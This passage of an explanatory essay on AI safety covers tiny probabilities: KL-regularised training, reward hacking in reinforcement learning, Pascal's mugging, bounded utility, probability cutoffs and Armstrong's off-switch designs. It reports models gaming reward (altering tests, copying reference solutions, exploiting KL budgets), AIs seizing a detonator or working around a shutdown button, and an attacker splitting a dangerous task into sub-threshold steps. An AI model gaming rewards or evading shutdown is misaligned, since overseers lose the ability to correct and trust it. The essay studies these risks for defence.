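They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and a separate copy of the model played the student. The agent's reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5 out of 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

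With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too and gave the agent a steady neutral score. The agent used most of its budget at the start to make silence likely. Once the silence had begun, the base model tended to continue it, so the agent needed little more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the base model to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

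A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain only if the base model gives it a probability of at least e^-10, or about one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the base model overestimated how often people do this, and training exploited the mistake. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theory assumes that dangerous plans are simple because they maximise reward, whereas silence was simple for other reasons. The trained model was also only a bad teacher, so the experiment didn't produce a dangerous plan.

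Despite these problems, Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence to another common measure, total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. A 1% limit on that distance would let an agent raise an outcome's probability to 1% whether it started at 10^-6 or 10^-1000.

They recommend changing the imitator instead. Their cautious version keeps a set of plausible theories about how people act, chosen as in Bengio and colleagues' tighter bound on harm, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true theory is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to take an action, so an agent close to the imitator is at least as close to the people. The imitator also then gives zero probability to any action whose true probability is zero. When the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder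 is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model.

### Rare behaviours in reinforcement learning

Recent experiments show that reinforcement learning can quickly make a rare behaviour common. Most of them study reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by altering the tests that check its code.

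*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a model's rate of reward hacking rose from 0.0% before reinforcement learning to 49.8% afterwards. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), several models started with rates near zero, even after an initial round of fine-tuning had primed them to hack. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero with the same training, so a developer can't predict the outcome from a low starting rate alone.

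How often a model hacks also depends on its training tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares two ways of training two models that already had a deliberately shaped character. After training that rewarded hacking, the models hacked on 52% and 13% of tasks in one coding test. After ordinary training on coding tasks, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%.

Reinforcement learning tends to change an output's probability in proportion to its current value. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an approximate update rule of this form, which resembles the equations biologists use for competing species. If each update doubles the probability of a rewarded behaviour while it is rare, a behaviour that starts at 10^-6 becomes common after about 20 updates. One that starts at 10^-1000 would take about 3,322, which is feasible for a long training run.

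The first reward is harder to get, since a model normally has to produce a behaviour before training can reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) used 12,800 answers in each training run of one experiment. A behaviour with a probability of 10^-6 per answer would have a 1.3% chance of appearing in such a run. In a run with a billion answers, it would appear about 1,000 times, but a behaviour with a probability of 10^-1000 would almost certainly not appear in either run.

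Once a rare success appears, the algorithm may give it extra weight. Many developers have the model answer each question several times, then weight each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 16 attempts get a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each success gets a weight of 1 if eight attempts succeed, but about 3.9 if only one does. *Kevin* (2025) describes this effect in a project to train models to write fast code for graphics processors. When a task was too hard for a small model, its only successful attempts were probably hacks, such as copying the reference solution, so training reinforced them disproportionately. Switching to a more capable model helped, but some hacking continued until the developers made the checks stricter.

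A behaviour can also spread without earning any reward itself. Soubki and colleagues show that training follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a behaviour that observers can recognise from the output alone, the equation is

change in average trait = covariance of the trait with the reweighting factor

The reweighting factor is an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If training favours outputs that happen to show a trait, the trait becomes more common, whether or not the trait caused the reward. Soubki and colleagues call this effect "trait hitchhiking".

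In the main example, a small model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. In a simpler simulation with a fixed list of possible outputs, a trait could not become more common if none of those outputs showed it.

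That limit is less secure in a neural network, because an update that makes one output more likely also changes the probabilities of similar ones. A model might first learn a small cheat that appears once in a million answers, and this could make a more serious cheat likely enough to appear and earn a reward. Training could therefore reach a behaviour that originally had a probability of 10^-1000, as long as each intermediate step is common enough to appear and earns some reward.

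The variety of training tasks may also determine which rare behaviours become common. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, presents a mathematical model of reward-seeking, the habit of reasoning about how to get reward instead of just doing the task. This habit can help on many tasks, while skills specific to one task may not. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more training environments it needs before it becomes dominant, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. Suppose, for illustration, that a habit a million times rarer needs four times as many environments. If the line continued that far, a habit with a probability of 10^-1000 would need more than 10^99 times as many environments as one with a probability of 10^-6. *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details seriously and proposes experiments to check the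 model's assumptions.

Developers can suppress newly discovered hacks with a strong KL penalty, but this can also suppress useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a heavier penalty reduced hacking but kept accuracy within three percentage points of the untrained model's. Another method, which penalised outputs that the initial model's default persona rarely produces, reduced hacking while keeping the gains in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty discourages any rare output, whether a clever correct solution or a hack, so developers need another way to tell them apart.

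## How an AI that maximises expected utility treats tiny probabilities

A very unlikely outcome can affect what an AI does even if it never happens, because the AI may take it into account when choosing. An agent that maximises expected utility weights the value of each outcome by its probability, so a 10^-6 chance of saving all 8 billion people is worth as much to it as saving 8,000 people for certain. At a probability of 10^-1000, the same rescue is worth 8 × 10^-991 of a life, and almost any other consideration outweighs it.

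An outcome with a probability of 10^-1000 can therefore determine the AI's choice only if its value is vast, on the scale of 10^1000 lives, or if the other considerations cancel so exactly that this outcome is the only difference left between the options. Some designers arrange such a cancellation on purpose, but both situations can also arise unintentionally.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known example of a vast value is in *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation for enormous numbers, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion. With a third arrow, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and a fourth arrow gives a vastly larger number still.

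The threat relies on the earlier rule that longer theories get exponentially smaller priors. Under that rule, a story of 3,322 bits has a prior of about 10^-1000. But a very short program can compute 3^^^^3, a number so large that multiplying it by 10^-1000 hardly changes it, so the number of victims can grow far faster than the probability shrinks.

Yudkowsky meant this as a problem for AI. A person would laugh and walk away, but an AI built to follow the calculation has no separate common sense to overrule it. He considered giving lower probabilities to theories that need a lot of computation. That would solve the problem, but he thought it was a hack. An AI that reasoned this way might conclude that distant galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation.

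*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the story into a dialogue with more manageable numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a reward the next day. Pascal values every happy day equally, without limit, and the wallet is worth one happy day to him. His credence that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant, is one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days. The expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over his wallet. If his credence had been 10^-1000, the mugger could still have got the wallet by promising 10^1002 days.

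Pascal could give less credence to larger promises, as he does with money when he doubts that the mugger even has 20,000 livres. This would protect him from every offer only if his credence fell at least as fast as the promised reward rose. The mugger gets around this defence by asking, before naming the reward, for Pascal's credence that the mugger would keep any promise at all.

Another reply, from a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, is that the possibilities cancel out because paying the stranger is as likely to cause the deaths as refusing. Someone answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the cancellation would have to be almost perfect, because even a difference of 10^-1000 between the two probabilities would determine the choice.

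### Bounded utility

The mugging fails if the agent's utility has an upper and a lower limit. Suppose an agent rates every outcome between 0 and 1. Changing an outcome of probability p from the worst possible to the best possible then raises the option's expected utility by p. An outcome with a probability of 10^-1000 can therefore change the option's expected utility by at most 10^-1000, however many lives or happy days it involves.

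If Pascal's wallet were worth a billionth of the range of his utility function, no promise with a credence of 10^-16 could persuade him to give it up, but one with a credence of 10^-6 still might. The range must also not be too wide compared with everyday stakes, because the mugging still works on an agent whose utility is bounded if the bound is high enough (Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*).

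The usual mathematical argument for maximising expected utility starts from a few axioms about rational preference, and Kosonen notes that these axioms imply that utility is bounded. But she also shows that if the value of a population is the sum of the value in each life, a bounded theory can recommend a gamble that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

### Goals that an AI can never be sure of having met

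Bounding an AI's utility function doesn't stop it from acting on tiny probabilities when the other considerations cancel out. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if nothing else the AI could do has a higher expected utility, it will keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks.

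Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if it has succeeded and 0 if it hasn't, and each check finds and corrects nine-tenths of the remaining errors. The probability it assigns to having failed is about 10^-6 after six checks and about 10^-1000 after a thousand. Each further check still raises expected utility slightly, and the AI has no other use for its resources, so it keeps checking. An agent with other goals would have stopped long before, because the same resources could do more good elsewhere.

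The doubt might shrink more slowly than this. If the AI's memory or camera is faulty, every check that relies on it could give the same wrong answer. Repeating the check would then be useless, but the AI would have a reason to build different instruments, which might take more resources than counting again.

A small penalty for each check is enough to stop the AI. If each check reduced utility by a billionth, the AI would stop after nine. It is hard to make the penalty cover everything people care about, since an AI penalised only for using electricity may still take their land. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's later book, also suggests short time horizons, risk-averse preferences and goals that need few resources. With a deadline of midnight, for example, the AI gains nothing by correcting a mistake at one in the morning, though it might still use everything it could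 get before midnight.

A commenter there proposed letting the AI settle for being about 90% certain. This removes the reason to keep checking, but it doesn't rule out extravagant plans. Any plan that makes success 90% likely would be acceptable, including one that starts by taking over all the factories in the country.

### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Unbounded utility makes an agent easy to exploit. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every alternative has drawbacks too, even bounded utility, which seems the obvious choice. In the paper's example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on, each time multiplying the reward by ten and lowering the probability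 by only a tenth of a percent.

| Exchanges accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under 50% |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 | just under 10^-6 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1.9 × 10^-22 |
| 2,301,434 | 10^2,301,434 | just under 10^-1000 |

In the original story, the devil stops after 50,000 exchanges, and the person dies almost at once. Each exchange looked good, but over all of them the person gave up a certain year of life for practically nothing. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features.

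- A reckless theory prefers some tiny chance of a large enough reward to any certain reward, however good the certain reward is and however tiny the chance.
- A timid theory at some point rejects a slightly riskier gamble, no matter how much larger the reward.
- A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The proof follows the devil's exchanges. If the theory is never timid, some larger reward always justifies a slightly lower probability, so each ticket in a suitable series is better than the one before. If preferences are also transitive, the final ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless. The third option, giving up transitivity, is open to exploitation too. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C may pay a small fee for each swap and end up with A again and less money.

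An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility function is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. Suppose a bounded agent's utility for y happy years is y/(y + 1,000). It accepts the first six exchanges, which leave it with a 99.4% chance of a million happy years. It refuses the seventh, and would refuse any other reward that came with the same extra risk. If its current ticket works, it already gives 99.9% of the highest possible utility, so no reward could make up for a further 0.1% chance of losing everything.

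The paperclip AI is an extreme case of timidity. Its utility is already close to the maximum, so it gains nothing from opportunities and acts only to remove the small risks that remain.

Beckstead and Thomas describe the same dilemma for bad outcomes. An agent that is reckless about suffering prefers a thousand years of misery for certain to a one-in-a-trillion chance of some much longer period of misery. An agent that is timid about suffering treats sufficiently large disasters as almost equally bad, so it may prefer a far larger disaster if it is slightly less likely. They think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about bad outcomes. A designer who gives an AI a lower limit on utility should therefore check that the AI can still distinguish a disaster that kills a million people from one that kills everybody.

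### The case for fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that some tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than any modest certain gain. It is close to what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Few philosophers defend it, but *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that rejecting it is worse than accepting it.

In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can give $2,000 to a malaria charity, which would certainly save one life, or to research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the very distant future. The research would allow infinitely many blissful lives if the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, and if the donation makes the difference. Even if the chance of success is 10^-100, a donor who maximises expected value should fund the research. Wilkinson admits that he finds this conclusion intuitively wrong.

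But he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. He cites experiments in which jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

Wilkinson also lists unwelcome consequences of rejecting fanaticism. One is having to turn down attractive exchanges like the devil's. Another is having to either rank gambles with the same structure differently or be absurdly sensitive to minute differences in probability. The bounded agent above ranks such gambles differently, since it accepts ten times the reward for a 0.1% higher risk when it starts with one year, but not when it starts with a million.

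A stranger problem is that events nobody can affect become relevant to decisions. Suppose an agent has bounded utility for the total happiness in the history of the world. The more happiness there has already been, the closer the agent's utility is to its limit and the less any additional happiness is worth. Whether the agent should take a gamble today may then depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Someone who rejects fanaticism may also have to rank two gambles one way while knowing that they would rank them differently if they learned more.

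Kosonen gives an example that counts against fanaticism. Satan offers to flip a coin that is heavily biased towards tails. Heads will create an enormous number of happy planets, but tails will mean fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth, after which he will return with the same offer. The chance of even one head in 20 million offers is far below 10^-1000. The number of planets is so large that a fanatical agent accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

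Wilkinson's objections are serious for a philosopher who wants to rank every possible gamble correctly, but less so for someone building an AI. An AI whose choices depend slightly on ancient Egypt is odd, but one that anyone can control by inventing a large enough number is dangerous. Designers therefore have a good practical reason to choose bounded utility, even if they accept Wilkinson's view about what is best.

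### Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff

Threshold discounting is another way to avoid fanaticism. The agent treats any probability below a chosen cutoff as zero and maximises expected utility over the remaining outcomes.

Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000, which is higher than any level on Borel's scale, came from mortality tables. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, translated by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), gives his reasoning. The odds against a 56-year-old man dying within a day were 10,189 to 1, yet healthy men of that age do not worry about dying that day. Buffon held that people fear death more than anything else, so he concluded that nobody should be moved by the fear or hope of anything this improbable. If a man insisted on buying one ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery every day, Buffon suggested betting him at even odds that he would die before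 he won.

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli approved of the method but proposed a lower number, 1 in 100,000, because the mortality tables include people who are already ill and a healthy man's risk is lower. Buffon replied that the difference hardly affected his main conclusions.

Nicholas Smith gave a more general argument for ignoring tiny probabilities in 2014. He argued that any practical rule must tolerate small errors, just as a builder can use a board that is two millimetres too wide. He concluded that for any gamble, there is some probability so low that a rational agent need not consider outcomes less likely than that. Wilkinson points out that on the reading Smith prefers, the cutoff for a gamble with finitely many outcomes is below the probability of the least likely one. An agent following that version of the rule would ignore none of the outcomes in such a gamble, so the rule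 doesn't rule out fanaticism.

Bradley Monton's 2019 argument rests on the fact that people live only once. An agent that gambles on tiny chances will very probably have a worse life than one that doesn't, and it has no further lives in which to make up for it. The usual argument that maximising expected utility gives the best results in the long run also depends on facing enough gambles. A service that handles billions of requests can expect gambles with a one-in-a-million chance to average out, but nobody will ever face enough gambles at 10^-1000 for that to happen.

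Monton found his own cutoff by asking what he would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player gets $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected payout, so the total is infinite. Monton would pay $50, which implies that he ignores any game longer than 50 tosses and so has a cutoff of roughly 10^-15. By the same reasoning, a player with a cutoff of 10^-6 would pay $19, and one with a cutoff of 10^-1000 would pay $3,321.

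### Testing a cutoff of one in a million

Suppose an AI ignores every outcome with a probability below 10^-6. Whether it ignores a risk depends on how finely it divides up the possibilities. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a reactor leaks this year is well above the cutoff. But a year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the chance of a leak starting in any given second is only about 3 × 10^-11. An AI that lists each second as a separate outcome would ignore the risk of a leak entirely. With 20 coin tosses, each exact sequence has a probability of about 9.5 × 10^-7, so the AI would have to ignore every possible sequence. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists this dependence on description among four objections to ignoring unlikely states.

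Ignored risks can also add up. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* takes an example from the philosophers Richard Chappell and Petra Kosonen in which an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth. A billion people could each build a missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If they all did, the chance of success would be about 63%. But if each person ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody builds a missile and everyone dies.

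The same thing could happen to an AI that serves many users. If each answer has a 10^-7 chance of causing serious harm, an AI that considers one request at a time will ignore the risk every time. At 12 billion requests a week, its answers would cause about 1,200 serious harms a week. Buffon's rule has the same flaw, because the daily risk of death it ignores, 1 in 10,190, adds up to about 3.5% a year.

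Applying the cutoff to a whole policy instead of a single action helps with both the missiles and the requests. The designer must then decide how much to include in a policy. If a policy covers everything the AI and its copies will ever do, a risk of 10^-15 per request may be too large to ignore.

Below the cutoff, the agent can't distinguish better options from worse ones. It would have no preference between a free missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of success and a free missile with half that chance. It would also be indifferent between a tiny risk of a broken window and an equal risk of human extinction.

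A cutoff also doesn't prevent recklessness at probabilities just above it. In the devil's game, an agent with a cutoff of 10^-6 could accept 13,808 exchanges, stopping only when the next ticket's probability fell below the cutoff. By then it would have traded a guaranteed year of life for roughly a one-in-a-million chance of a longer one. With a cutoff of 10^-1000, it would accept more than two million exchanges.

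### Better ways to ignore small risks

Kosonen's thesis examines several repairs that philosophers have proposed: naive, lexical, state, stochastic and tail discounting, which differ in what they ignore. Naive discounting ignores every outcome whose probability is below a cutoff, so it fails when an outcome is split into many versions that each fall below it. Tail discounting ranks outcomes by value and, for each one, uses the total probability of getting something at least that good or, at the other end of the ranking, at least that bad. If this total is below the cutoff, the outcome's value is replaced with the most extreme value that isn't negligible.

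Tail discounting solves the reactor problem. If leaks are equally bad whenever they start, the chance of an outcome at least that bad is still one in a thousand, so the AI can't ignore the risk by treating a leak that starts in each second as a separate outcome. But it still depends on whether the agent considers one action or a whole policy.

Every version of discounting small probabilities can also violate the independence axiom, a standard axiom of rational preference. The axiom requires that if X is better than Y, a chance of X is better than an equal chance of Y. An agent that ignores probabilities below a cutoff may be indifferent between the two once the chance is small enough. Kosonen finds that someone could exploit this through a series of offers that leaves the agent with a sure loss, and she considers this a difficult challenge for anyone who favours discounting.

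The philosopher Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, assesses a risk by how abnormal it would be rather than how improbable it is. A possibility is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation, given the agent's evidence. Suppose a driver chooses between two grocery shops, and the road to one passes some embassies. Taking that road carries a minute chance of hitting an envoy's car, derailing vital negotiations and causing a nuclear war. Smith argues that the driver may ignore this risk, because a nuclear war caused by a trip to the shops would need a great deal of explanation. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, uses similar links between everyday actions and the far future to construct a version of Pascal's mugging that doesn't involve magic.

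An outcome can be improbable without being abnormal. In the earlier example of 3,322 coins, all heads would need an explanation but a mixed sequence wouldn't, although each has a probability of about 10^-1000. A test based on abnormality therefore avoids the splitting problem, since dividing ordinary possibilities more finely doesn't make any of them abnormal. But it seems the agent would still have to consider winning a fair lottery with 10^1000 tickets, because some ticket has to win and no explanation is needed for why it was a particular one. A large enough prize could then still lead the agent to buy a ticket.

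Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson object that Smith's test could let people ignore severe risks, such as high levels of the radioactive gas radon in building materials. Smith replies that a low average level of radon doesn't make a high reading abnormal, but that a high reading would be abnormal after a thorough test had found none. He accepts that people may sometimes ignore even extreme dangers. This should make a safety engineer uneasy, because a disaster caused by an AI that had passed a thorough audit would need a special explanation, so Smith's test could let people ignore that risk.

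They also object that an agent could choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse, if the two differ only in a possibility the agent ignores. Smith suggests breaking such ties by ordinary expected utility, with every possibility included. This is sensible for a person, but it would make the paperclip AI start checking again. Once the AI's remaining doubt is small or abnormal enough to ignore, stopping and checking again are tied, and the tie-break favours checking again. Without the tie-break, the AI has no reason to prefer either option.

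Another critic objects that small risks add up to large ones, while abnormality doesn't add up in the same way. Smith (2026) argues in *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* that reinterpreting the theory avoids this objection "to an extent".

### When the probability itself is vague

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, finds it much easier to defend rounding small probabilities down to zero when they are vague credences that reflect ignorance about how the world works than when they follow from a well-understood system.

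Rethink Priorities argues that evidence has limited resolution. Someone measuring a board with a ruler marked in centimetres might be able to tell that it is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, suppose a mugger promises a billion dollars for a wallet containing one dollar, and the owner's credence in the promise is one in a billion. If the owner refuses, a second mugger might turn up and offer two billion. Whether to refuse depends on whether the probability of that happening is above or below one in two billion, and nobody has evidence that precise. It concludes that treating such credences as zero can be reasonable.

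On this view the cutoff is less arbitrary, because it depends on how precise the evidence is. If 3,322 coins are fair, the chance that they all land heads is perfectly precise, so the argument gives no reason to round it down, even though it is only about 10^-1000. The argument applies much better to a credence of 10^-6 that someone got by multiplying two guesses.

Rethink Priorities admits that the asteroid remains a hard case. If the evidence shows only that a missile's chance of success is somewhere between zero and one in 900 million, rounding down to zero could be fatal. Rethink Priorities suggests choosing a value near the top of the range when underestimating would be much worse than overestimating. Many AI risks are like this, because an easy precaution could prevent a catastrophe. But when either choice could lead to an unlikely disaster, for example because the precaution could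 itself cause harm, the evidence may be too coarse to show which error is worse.

### An agent that knows it may be wrong

An agent could also keep maximising expected utility but correct for its own mistakes. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the lost wallet, and they plan how to respond to the next mugger.

In a simple case, half of all muggers are honest with a probability of 10^-16 and the other half with a probability of 10^-20, but Pascal can't tell the two kinds apart and guesses at random. Whatever he guesses, the true average probability of honesty is about 5 × 10^-17. A mugger asks for his estimate and promises a reward whose expected value, by that estimate, is 1.5 times the value of the wallet.

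| Pascal's estimate | Promised happy days | True expected value, in wallets |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 0.75 |
| 10^-20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | about 7,500 |

Pascal should plan to refuse the mugger who seems more honest and accept the offer of the one who seems less honest. If he estimates that a mugger is very unlikely to keep his promise, that estimate is more likely to be too low, and the mugger has already raised the reward to make up for it.

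Pascal objects that he would ignore his guesses if he knew they were worthless. Arnauld agrees, but replies that real estimates contain some information and some error, and that Pascal could misjudge how much of each. Errors that are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low still raise his expected values. For example, the average of 10^-16, 10^-15 and 10^-14 is 3.7 × 10^-15, nearly four times the middle value. Arnauld thinks that people who compare speculative projects with proven ones should often scale down their estimates for this reason.

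The correction makes an agent harder to exploit with modest exaggerations, but it is always finite, so a large enough promise still outweighs it. An AI that faces someone who can promise any amount therefore also needs a limit on utility or some other rule.

### Cutoffs for AI agents

Proposals to build threshold discounting into AI agents are at an early stage. The basic idea is to treat offers like the mugger's as hostile inputs and have the agent ignore probabilities below a cutoff that varies with context. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), a post on LessWrong, tries to base a formal definition of such a cutoff on an assumption behind expected utility theory, but concedes that the result is still somewhat arbitrary.

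A designer would have to settle the questions that philosophers have left open, including how the agent groups outcomes and how many actions it considers together. An attacker who knew the answers could exploit them. For example, if an agent refuses any step with more than a 10^-6 chance of contributing to a disaster, an attacker could divide a dangerous task into thousands of steps that each fall below the limit. To prevent this, the agent would need to keep a running total of the risks it had ignored, similar to the error budgets of the self-modifying agents described earlier.

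Today's chatbots have no explicit list of outcomes and utilities to which a programmer could apply a probability cutoff. A developer can add a cutoff to the software around a model, such as a planner that scores the model's proposed actions. Only tests of the model's choices could show whether training has given the model itself a tendency to pursue or ignore tiny chances.

Ordinary software already contains cutoffs that nobody chose. Because of the rounding described earlier, a planner that adds up utilities in double precision ignores a 10^-1000 chance of even the best possible outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The mugger's offer instead produces an error. A program that multiplies 10^-1000 by 10^1002 in double precision stores the probability as zero, the reward as infinity, and their product as the error value "not a number". What the agent does next depends on how its programmer handled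 errors. If the programmer stored logarithms instead, the program correctly calculates that the offer is worth 100 wallets, and an agent with unbounded utility and no cutoff pays the mugger.

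## Safety designs that rely on an event that almost never happens

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, has proposed several designs that deliberately make an AI's choice depend only on what would happen in a very unlikely event, such as its off switch failing or nobody reading its answers. The AI acts as if that event were certain, while its beliefs stay accurate.

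### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a powerful AI whose goals nobody fully understands. A guard keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI if it turns against people. But the AI has a reason to take control of the detonator or the guard first.

Armstrong's solution is utility indifference, in which designers adjust the AI's utility so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a chosen event. Here the event is a random one, such as a quantum measurement, that determines whether the detonator works.

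1. Group together all the possible worlds that have the same history up to the measurement.
2. In each group, find the AI's average utility if the detonator works and if it fails.
3. Add the difference to the utility of every world in which it works, so that the two averages are equal.

Suppose the AI expects a utility of 80 if the detonator fails and 10 if it works. The designers add 70 to the utility of every world in which it works, so the AI now expects 80 either way. If the AI turned against people, it would probably not disarm the explosives first, because the plan is simpler without that step. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before the measurement don't depend on how likely the detonator is to fail. The designers can therefore make failure extremely unlikely, and the AI will still plan as if the detonator were going to fail.

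The probability of failure can't be exactly zero, because the average in step 2 would then be zero divided by zero. Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement partly for this reason. If the event were merely unknown, a clever AI might work out the result in advance and reduce one of the probabilities to zero.

### The false thermodynamic miracle

Armstrong later described a simpler design. Suppose a developer wants a main AI to act as if a helper AI will stay off, even though the developer plans to switch the helper on. The developer sends an ON code of 100 binary digits along a wire that runs through a noisy gas. The helper starts if it receives exactly this code and erases itself if it receives anything else.

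The code nearly always arrives unchanged. Very occasionally, the random motion of the gas molecules wipes it out and replaces it with a random signal, which Armstrong calls a thermodynamic miracle. Let X be this event, and assume that the main AI can't affect its probability. The developer gives the main AI a constant utility C in every world where X doesn't happen, and an ordinary utility u in worlds where it does. If the AI takes action A, its expected utility is

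P(not X) × C + P(X) × u(X, A)

The first term is the same for every action. The second multiplies every action's utility by the same number, P(X), which doesn't change their order. The AI therefore chooses the action with the highest u(X, A), as if X were certain. Suppose C is 5, and that if X happens, cautious behaviour has a utility of 10 and reckless behaviour a utility of 4.

| P(X) | Expected utility of caution | Expected utility of recklessness | Difference |
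|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 5.000005 | 4.999999 | 6 × 10^-6 |
| 10^-1000 | 5 + 5 × 10^-1000 | 5 − 10^-1000 | 6 × 10^-1000 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In theory, the AI behaves identically at 10^-6 and 10^-1000. Only at exactly zero does it lose its reason to prefer caution.

If X happens, the helper receives 100 random digits, which match the ON code with a probability of 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. The main AI knows that the helper will almost certainly start, but it acts as if the helper will almost certainly stay off, because the helper stays off in nearly all the worlds where the main AI's actions affect its utility.

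When the ON code arrives unchanged, as everyone expected, either the signal got through, in which case the AI's utility is constant, or the gas erased the code and happened to replace it with the same code. The AI's choices matter only in the second case, so it now acts as if this "false miracle" had happened and the helper were on. It knew beforehand that it would probably change course in this way, but it didn't prepare because the change occurs in only about one in 10^30 of the worlds it cares about.

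In *Utility vs Probability*, Armstrong shows that the trick is an extreme case of a general rule. If the AI can't affect whether X happens, doubling the utility differences between its actions in worlds where X happens changes its choices exactly as doubling the odds of X would. A commenter therefore asked how the design is safer than giving the AI false beliefs. Armstrong replied that he preferred it mainly because all the suggestions he had heard for false beliefs seemed to fail. Although the AI's choices are the same in both cases, an AI with accurate beliefs has no mistake to discover later, and people who can read its predictions can still use them.

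### How small the probability can be in practice

Armstrong's proofs don't show how small P(X) can be in a real machine with imperfect parts. The estimates from here to the end of the discussion of rival causes are new calculations, not results from his papers.

The design requires utility to be exactly constant whenever X doesn't happen. Suppose it leaks slightly, so that recklessness raises the AI's utility by d in the worlds it is supposed to ignore, while caution is better by G if X happens. The AI chooses caution only if

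P(X) × G > P(not X) × d

Since P(not X) is almost 1, the design fails once d exceeds about P(X) × G. For example, a programmer might forget to exclude the cost of electricity from the constant, so that caution lowers utility by a billionth of a unit in every world. If G is 1 and P(X) is 10^-6, the expected gain from caution is a thousand times d, and the design works. If P(X) is 10^-1000, d is 10^991 times the expected gain, and the AI saves electricity instead of being cautious. With bounded utility, the designer can't compensate by making G very large. The double-precision rounding described earlier would also erase the gain.

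*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a simple case in which a small difference in reward decides what an AI does. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI tries to learn a person's goals and serve them. One naive version of utility indifference sets the reward for shutting down equal to whatever reward the AI would expect after reaching the shutdown button. The AI then lets people shut it down if avoiding the button would earn it slightly less reward, but it may still have an incentive to find a way around the button.

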